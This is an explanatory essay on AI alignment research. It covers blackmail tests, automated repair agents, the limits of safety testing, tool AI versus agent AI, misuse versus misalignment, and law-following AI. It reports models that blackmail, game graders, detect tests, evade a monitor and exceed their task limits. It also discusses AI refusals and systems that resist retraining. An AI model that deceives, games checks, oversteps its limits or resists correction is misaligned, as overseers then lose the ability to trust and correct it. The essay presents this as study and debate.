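In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Tests on a smaller model suggested that such gains last through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, reports less encouraging results. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good AIs or bad ones. The two companies used different models, documents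 and tests, so both results may be right, but the method hasn't yet been shown to work generally.

Kutasov and colleagues also attribute the original blackmail to Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. In their account, when Claude acted as an agent, it treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

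This supports the view that the blackmail was mostly imitation, so the repair may show only that training can correct a habit learned from science fiction, not that it can remove a goal. The more worrying behaviour, such as o3's attempts to please its grader, grew during training that rewarded it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages it. Anthropic has used the methods on every released model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 still attacked a company it had recognised as real.

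Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice examples, since some training carries over to new situations and much of it doesn't. Researchers mostly find out which training carries over by trying it.

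### AI agents that repair other models

Much of this work is trying one method after another. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it. The study covered ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (deferring to whatever the user believes). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip, and the agents could see one another's results.

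The agents worked to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the measure was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, and failing to improve on either gives zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by mastering a single test.

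For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

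Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Even if the agents' ideas were much worse on average, a developer could afford to try far more of them. This should greatly increase the progress made per extra dollar on faults that people can measure.

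Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The repaired models became worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, and the check on general ability was too coarse to reject them. The title of a later version of the paper drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-Characterized" failures.

In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full safety training scored 72%.

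Agents assigned to fix reward hacking sometimes did it themselves. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent retested the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the methods behind the main results came from cheating that the monitor detected.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. A bad method usually scores badly on a benchmark, but people who have to judge a long argument about safety may miss a mistake in it, and cheap agents can produce many such arguments.

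### Why a better score doesn't prove a better goal

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on the blackmail tests, but it was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later models. The model could also detect that it was being tested, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives as another reason to distrust its 0% misbehavior rate. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress some of that awareness, it misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. Altering a model's internal activity can also disturb it in other ways, so 8% is only a rough guide to how often it would misbehave outside a test.

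Some arithmetic shows why passing tests may prove so little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. If a model like that passes a safety test 99% of the time, and a model with good goals also passes 99% of the time, then after a pass the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 10%

and a thousand more passes would leave it there. A harder test that caught the first kind of model half the time would cut the chance to about 5% after one pass. What matters is whether a test separates the two explanations.

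The experiment on o3 separated them by changing what the model believed about its grader. An ordinary honesty test could have missed the problem.

The most important test is whether an AI system would go rogue in situations where it could really succeed, and nobody can run that test safely. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls such situations "dangerous inputs". Developers have to study the system's behaviour where failure is harmless and predict from that how it would behave on dangerous inputs.

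Large numbers of tests don't fill this gap. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, then by a standard statistical rule we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, agents doing a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 of them. The rule also holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet, and no sample of today's office work includes a real chance to take over.

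Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose safety case METR reviewed, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

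Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

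Safety that depends on models' limited abilities lasts only until the next few models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found the catastrophic risk from the July models low. But it found that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, and such automation would bring more capable models sooner.

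Investigators have learned a great deal from the reasoning that models write down, as they did after the break-in at Hugging Face, but this evidence is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If that succeeds, verification might become much easier, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. *Returning to ARC* adds that even optimists usually expect current ways of preventing malicious behaviour to fail at some point, and that nobody knows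 when.

Today's models may still have fairly good goals. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned", and that he might even trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person. He was still very worried about future models. These views are consistent if correction has worked fairly well so far but nobody can show that it will keep working.

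### Systems without goals

If nobody can verify a machine's goal, it might be safer to build machines that don't have one. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in 2012. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. What Karnofsky called a "tool AI" does the same calculation but shows it to the user instead, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't steer the car.

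On the farm whose pumps emptied the river, a tool would show that drawing all 100 units of water gives the biggest harvest. The farmer would see that this dries up the river and ask for another plan. The objective is still faulty, but it does no harm because a person with ordinary concerns reviews the plan before the pumps run.

This works as long as the farmer can follow the plan. A tool that proposes thousands of pump settings an hour has to summarise them, and if it isn't designed to account for what people care about, the summary may leave out the river. People in a hurry also stop checking, as did the officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names. A tool AI therefore depends on its users having the time and knowledge to reject bad advice.

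The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version for whole economies in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which advanced AI consists of many separate services. Each service does a limited job with limited time and resources, then stops. One might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost. Even AI research could be divided this way. Together the services could do whatever people hope to get from a superintelligence, but no single system would need a long-term plan for the world. Drexler allows for agents too, as long as their tasks are bounded.

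*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) goes further and proposes Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals in the world and no means of acting on it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability.

A Scientist AI is meant to learn in a way that keeps human aims out. An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would write, so it can pick up people's motives along with their knowledge. A Scientist AI would instead treat each statement as something to explain. If a mayor writes that a bridge is safe, one explanation is that the bridge is safe, and another is that the mayor wants to be re-elected. The system would weigh these explanations against the rest of its evidence. If someone asked about the bridge, it would give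 its own conclusion about whether the bridge is safe rather than repeat the mayor's claim.

Such a system could also act as a guardrail for agents, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power grid, and two theories fit what is known about the grid. The first has an 80% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% risk of a blackout. The second has a 20% chance and implies a 30% risk. The overall risk is

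0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ 6%

If the operators allow no more than 1%, the guardrail blocks the change. A system that used only the more likely theory would have allowed it.

So far, the mathematics behind Scientist AI is more developed than the system itself. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived limits on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true, and tested them in a small simulation. A working system would need neural networks to approximate the plausible theories of the real world, because nobody can list them all, and the guarantee would be only as good as the approximation. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system, with about $30 million in funding. As of December 2026, none of the strongest public models is a Scientist AI.

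Even with a finished version, people would still have to define harm, and an agent behind the guardrail would still have its own goals. Developers would also have to show that the question-answerer hadn't acquired goals during training. This brings back the problem of verification, though it is probably easier here because the design does less to encourage goals.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

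The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will replace tools because they have two advantages. The first is economic. A firm whose software only recommends trades will lose money to a firm whose software makes them, because the first has to wait for a person to read each recommendation. The second is that agents should become more intelligent, since a system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiment to try next will learn faster than one that waits for questions. If he is right, anyone who insists on tools will end up with slower and less capable AI than their rivals.

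The economic prediction has held up very well. In 2022 people used the leading language models mostly to produce text, so the models were close to the tools Karnofsky described. Turning one into an agent took little more than a program that prompts the model for its next action, carries it out and returns the result. A hobbyist released such a program, Auto-GPT, within weeks of GPT-4's launch in March 2023. It worked poorly, but companies then trained their models for this kind of work. By 2026, agents were writing software, doing research and breaking into computers.

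The prediction about intelligence has held up less completely. Reinforcement learning that lets a model try different lines of reasoning has produced much better reasoners, as Branwen would expect. But AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and takes no actions, earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A tool can still be excellent when the question is well defined and there is plenty of data.

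Drexler was also partly right, because many of the agents of 2026 look like services. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent had a narrow job and a deadline, started every attempt afresh and couldn't grade its own work. The agents rarely cheated, and mostly in minor ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had bounded tasks, but they worked together and went far beyond them, so bounded tasks seem to help only when agents stay within them.

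This trend is awkward for people who see AI as an instrument in human hands. Their description fits Google Maps and face-recognition systems very well but fits agents less well, because an agent's user chooses the goal and leaves most of the means to the machine, leaving more to it as tasks get longer. They can fairly reply that companies and armies chose to build agents and could choose otherwise. But a company that gives up agents while its rivals keep them loses business, so the choice belongs to governments, and some governments are buying agents for their own armies.

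A narrower rule has better prospects. Governments could require tools instead of agents in the few places where a mistake would be terrible and a delay would do little harm, such as changes to the safety systems of a nuclear power station. AI research is a much harder case. An agent with bad goals could do the most lasting damage there, by passing those goals on to the models it helps to train, but Chen and colleagues also found agents cheap and effective at correcting the faults of other models.

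## Whether reducing one risk raises the other

A method that makes AI agents follow instructions reliably will work for a secret police force as well as for a hospital. Progress against unwanted machine goals could therefore make human misuse easier. If it does, any ranking of the two risks needs to account for how work on one affects the other.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call the trade-off between these risks the alignment dilemma. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system better than people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI with goals its designers didn't intend might take power from humanity, for the reasons Bostrom and Carlsmith give. Making it do what its operators want would let them take power from everyone else. Successful alignment therefore seems to create a danger of misuse, because a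 would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with a system that ignores orders.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that alignment raises the risk of misuse by definition, since a completely aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Researchers call this property intent alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment doesn't have to raise that risk. A system is always aligned with somebody, and if it served everyone whose interests matter, there would be no outsiders for it to harm.

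Alignment can also be static or dynamic. Suppose a city council builds a statically aligned system to pursue its current goal of reducing traffic. A later mayor who wants to use the system to track opponents will find it hard to redirect, but so will a later council that wants more parks. A dynamically aligned system would follow each new set of wishes, good or bad. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a partly aligned system might be the most dangerous because it could obey a terrible order and still take over later.

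### Which techniques make misuse easier

Whether the tradeoff is real therefore depends on the methods developers use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assess several.

| Technique | What it does | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Rewards answers that people, or another model, prefer | Raises it, because the system becomes more useful and easier to direct |
| Representation engineering | Alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, for example | Raises it, because the same method can make the model less honest |
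| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction | Raises it, because a new owner can "correct" the system too |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | May lower it, by blocking prompts designed to get round a model's refusals |

Developers usually use feedback to train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpful, honest answers are as useful to a poisoner as to a chemist. Harmlessness training counters this, but users keep finding prompts that defeat it, and a little further training can undo it while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact, as happened with Llama 2. Harmlessness therefore seems less durable than the helpfulness and honesty that wrongdoers can exploit. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", an Anthropic paper on a method in which a model supplies the feedback, says that the method makes it "easier to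 train pernicious systems".

Any user can try to get around a model's refusals, but altering its internal activity requires access to its weights. The most dangerous potential misusers are therefore its designers, any government that can coerce them, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. Their argument seems right for capable agents but much weaker for the misuse that has already happened. Better alignment would do little to improve face-recognition software or Xinjiang's police platform, but it could make an army of autonomous machines much more effective.

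They see robustness as a good candidate for avoiding the tradeoff, although a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to correct. Another candidate is AI control, which uses measures such as monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage a system can do even if its goals are bad. They also propose a research programme, "worst-case AI safety", to look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over a machine's behaviour.

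Laws and institutions may avoid the tradeoff more often. Slowing a race between companies or states, requiring outsiders to assess a system before release, and making developers liable for harm should reduce both risks, or at least one without raising the other. Publishing a model's weights is an exception, because it helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely but also lets more people misuse the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because a society can't restrain a machine that can already overpower it.

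### A simple model

They don't recommend giving up on alignment, since it may be worth some extra misuse. How much depends on the size of each risk, which a small model can make explicit. Let q be the chance that a powerful system obeys its operators, r the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and m the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is

(1 − q)r + qm

so raising q helps only when r is greater than m. The numbers below are invented.

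| | r | m | Total risk if q is 50% | Total risk if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobedience is more dangerous | 40% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Obedience is more dangerous | 10% | 20% | 15% | 19% |

In the second row, research that makes machines more obedient raises the total risk. But if laws and limits on access cut m from 20% to 5%, raising q from 50% to 90% would reduce the total from 7.5% to 5.5%. The same cut in m would remove 13.5 percentage points of risk if q were 90%, compared with 7.5 if q were 50%. So work on the two problems can be complementary, even though alignment can raise the risk of misuse.

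Nobody has good estimates of r and m. In *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability*, Peter4444 (2022) asked other forum users for comparisons of the risks and their tractability. Rohin Shah replied that this mostly hadn't been done, and pointed to one survey, which found large disagreement. Saeri and colleagues have since asked experts how likely each kind of catastrophe is overall. The experts' answers are closer to estimates of (1 − q)r and qm than of r and m, and nobody can calculate r and m from them without knowing q.

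The model also leaves out a good deal:

- Obedience isn't all or nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing their assigned task while ignoring its limits.
- The risk from an obedient system depends on who gives the orders, and m would be far higher for a secret police force than for a hospital.
- The two catastrophes may not be equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than a permanent dictatorship should give r more weight if disobedient machines are likelier to cause extinction.
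- People respond to success. If systems usually obey, armies and companies will hand them more power, so the remaining failures could do more damage.

A system might also obey most orders but refuse catastrophic ones. If it refuses a share s of the catastrophic orders, the risk from an obedient system falls to (1 − s)m. In the second row of the table, raising q would then help if s were greater than one half.

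### Is there really a distinction?

The model assumes that people can tell harm by an obedient machine from harm by a disobedient one. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) suggests dropping the distinction. People have to use a tool throughout a crime, but they will misuse an agent by telling it to carry out a task. The agent may then hack and gather money just as one with a bad goal of its own would, so the two cases differ mainly in how they begin.

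Ngo, who drew on research at OpenAI, also argues that the technical work overlaps. Developers need similar tools to watch for a misbehaving model and for a malicious user. A model that secretly plans to change its behaviour resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted, because an unusual input makes either one behave completely differently.

Ngo thinks who is involved often matters more for policy. Someone worried about terrorists making biological weapons may want to keep models closed, while someone worried about states, which will have capable models anyway, may want open models to help with defence. Ngo proposes a single category, the "misaligned coalition", for any group of people and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately, whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

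The evidence from 2026 supports this only in part. *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of the misuse of Claude that Anthropic had detected. Agents did more and more of the reconnaissance, theft, propaganda and surveillance, but people still chose the targets, set the goals and reviewed important results. So there are still human decisions to detect and punish well after the first step. However, some surveillance systems kept running locally after their users lost access to the model, and the fully automated attacks that Google reported in November fit Ngo's description even better.

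*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a case that belongs to both categories. Bob can buy an AI system that will make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that if this continues, such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the machines put all the resources in the universe into keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. This is misalignment because the strange goal is the machines', and misuse because Bob knowingly accepted the result. To the legislators who left the choice to Bob, it may even have been an accident.

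Stopping one buyer wouldn't help, because his competitors would buy the system. Researchers call this a structural risk, meaning that the harm comes from interactions among many people or systems and not from any one of them. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most existential risk from AI is structural. Calling a catastrophe an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, while calling it misuse suggests that someone malicious wanted it. Krueger thinks the more likely culprits are fairly ordinary people who will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

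Readers who replied to Krueger pointed out that people get blamed for accidents, such as a crash caused by a driver who shuts their eyes on a dare. They also thought it mattered whether the people who switched on a deadly machine wanted the deaths. For mixed cases, one reader usefully suggested that if someone tries to become dictator but the AI doesn't obey, the case should count as an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes no longer affect the outcome. By that rule, Bob's case is mainly misalignment.

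Krueger's objection still exposes a gap in the definition of misuse. A company that releases a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster has accepted that risk, but it may sincerely hope the disaster never happens. A law against malicious use wouldn't apply to that company, and better alignment methods wouldn't help if it was too rushed to use them.

### Harm within the rules

Some harm can occur even when people have no bad purpose and the machine follows its instructions. In the essay that discusses Volkswagen, Schneier defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted. Tax loopholes are hacks in this sense, and he expects AI to find them as it now finds flaws in software.

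Suppose a company asks an AI agent to lower its tax bill, and the agent finds a legal loophole that no accountant had noticed. The agent has done what it was told, and nobody has broken the law. But if 10,000 companies' agents find the same loophole in a week, the government could lose a great deal of revenue before parliament can close it.

Language models can already find legal loopholes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used them to find a substantial number in German law that, as far as the researchers knew, no one had recorded before. The researchers published only examples that they thought would cause no serious harm. Courts usually deal with such loopholes by interpreting the law sensibly, but the researchers doubt that this will be enough once legal reasoning is cheap. They suggest that lawmakers use AI to check legislation before passing it.

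The same behaviour can also count as either misuse or misalignment. Schneier and Raghavan mention an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user hadn't intended that, so it was misalignment, but if the user had found out and asked the agent to do it again, that would have been misuse.

### Why keep the categories?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind treats misuse and misalignment separately. They group risks by remedy, and a hostile person requires different remedies from a hostile AI system. They accept that the two risks overlap, since a misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights.

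The proposed defenses against misuse include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights from theft, restricting access to vetted users and training models to refuse harmful requests. The proposed defenses against misalignment include better ways for people to supervise work they can't easily judge, training that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and security that treats the AI as an untrusted insider. Monitoring and access controls appear on both lists, as Ngo would predict. The other measures differ because vetting users does nothing about a system with a bad goal, and a perfect method of supervision would help a tyrant make an AI do exactly what he wants.

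That is a convincing reason to keep the distinction when choosing a remedy. However, Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. This definition suits a company worried about hackers, but it leaves out a developer who misuses its own system and any army or police force whose purposes the developer shares. Their plan also excludes structural risks, because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't provide. A company could carry out the whole plan and still supply an obedient system to a government that uses it for persecution.

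### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One proposal tries to reduce both risks with one kind of AI agent. *Law-Following AI*, by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues, argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It calls agents without that limit "AI henchmen". In a government staffed by henchmen, they could carry out illegal orders that human officials might have refused.

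The article gives two reasons why agents won't obey the law by default. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will do what its operator wants, so even an honest operator may have an agent that breaks the law. And an agent that does what its operator wants will break the law if the operator asks it to. Solving intent alignment would remove only the first problem.

Developers could instead train agents to follow ethical principles, but then the developers would choose the principles. The article cites the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse people when asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943. Law has a better claim to authority, at least in a republic, because elected representatives make it and courts settle disputes over its meaning. Today's models can also read ordinary legal texts, so programmers wouldn't have to translate every statute into code.

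O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that have no legal personality. For AI agents used by government, O'Keefe and colleagues favour testing before deployment, because officials' legal immunities weaken the deterrent effect of later lawsuits. They support such tests most strongly where abuse would be most dangerous, as in the army, the police and prisons.

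A law-following system could prevent some flagrant abuses, such as an order to fire on a parliament, but would do little about legal ones. It could have helped US agencies to buy location data, or Hungarian police to identify Pride marchers under the new law. It might even look for lawful routes to an abusive end. Shapiro (2026) points out in *Posting Through the Singularity* that machines that take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them did can find the loopholes before lawyers do.

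The proposal also depends on solving much of the alignment problem, because a developer who can't reliably make an agent follow instructions can't reliably make it follow the law either.

### Whose values does a refusal express?

A more basic objection is that a machine that refuses orders is acting on its own values, which is what people who fear machine goals want to prevent. O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post that introduced the idea, describes a system with a motive to obey the rules whether or not the person in charge wants it to. A commander could fairly see that as a machine with its own goals. The appeals court in Anthropic's case worried about models that shut down during operations.

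By the usual definition, such a refusal isn't misalignment, because the developers intended it. It can still do harm, for example if an air-defence system misreads the rules on civilian aircraft and refuses to shoot down a missile. But refusing is much less dangerous than intervening, because when a system declines an order and stops, people can still overrule it or do the job themselves. A system that sabotages the operation or locks the commander out has begun to pursue an outcome against human resistance, and it could resist just as strongly when it was wrong.

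Doing nothing can still help one side, though. *Law-Following AI* quotes a suggestion that military systems could stay inactive in a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. In Davidson's example of a coup, the plotter would want most of the army's machines to do the same.

Somebody also has to choose the rules and decide who may change them. The systems won't keep refusing if a ruler can have them retrained at will. Systems that resist retraining may be able to resist a tyrant, but then nobody will be able to correct a mistake in their values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that goal stability, a system's tendency to preserve its own goals, could make some misuse harder but a takeover more likely.

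A possible compromise is a system that refuses unlawful orders but always accepts retraining. Several independent bodies, such as a court, a legislative committee and the developer, would have to approve any change to what it will refuse. This would keep the machine correctable without leaving the corrections to one person. But a ruler who once needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers would now need only that of the few people who control the training.
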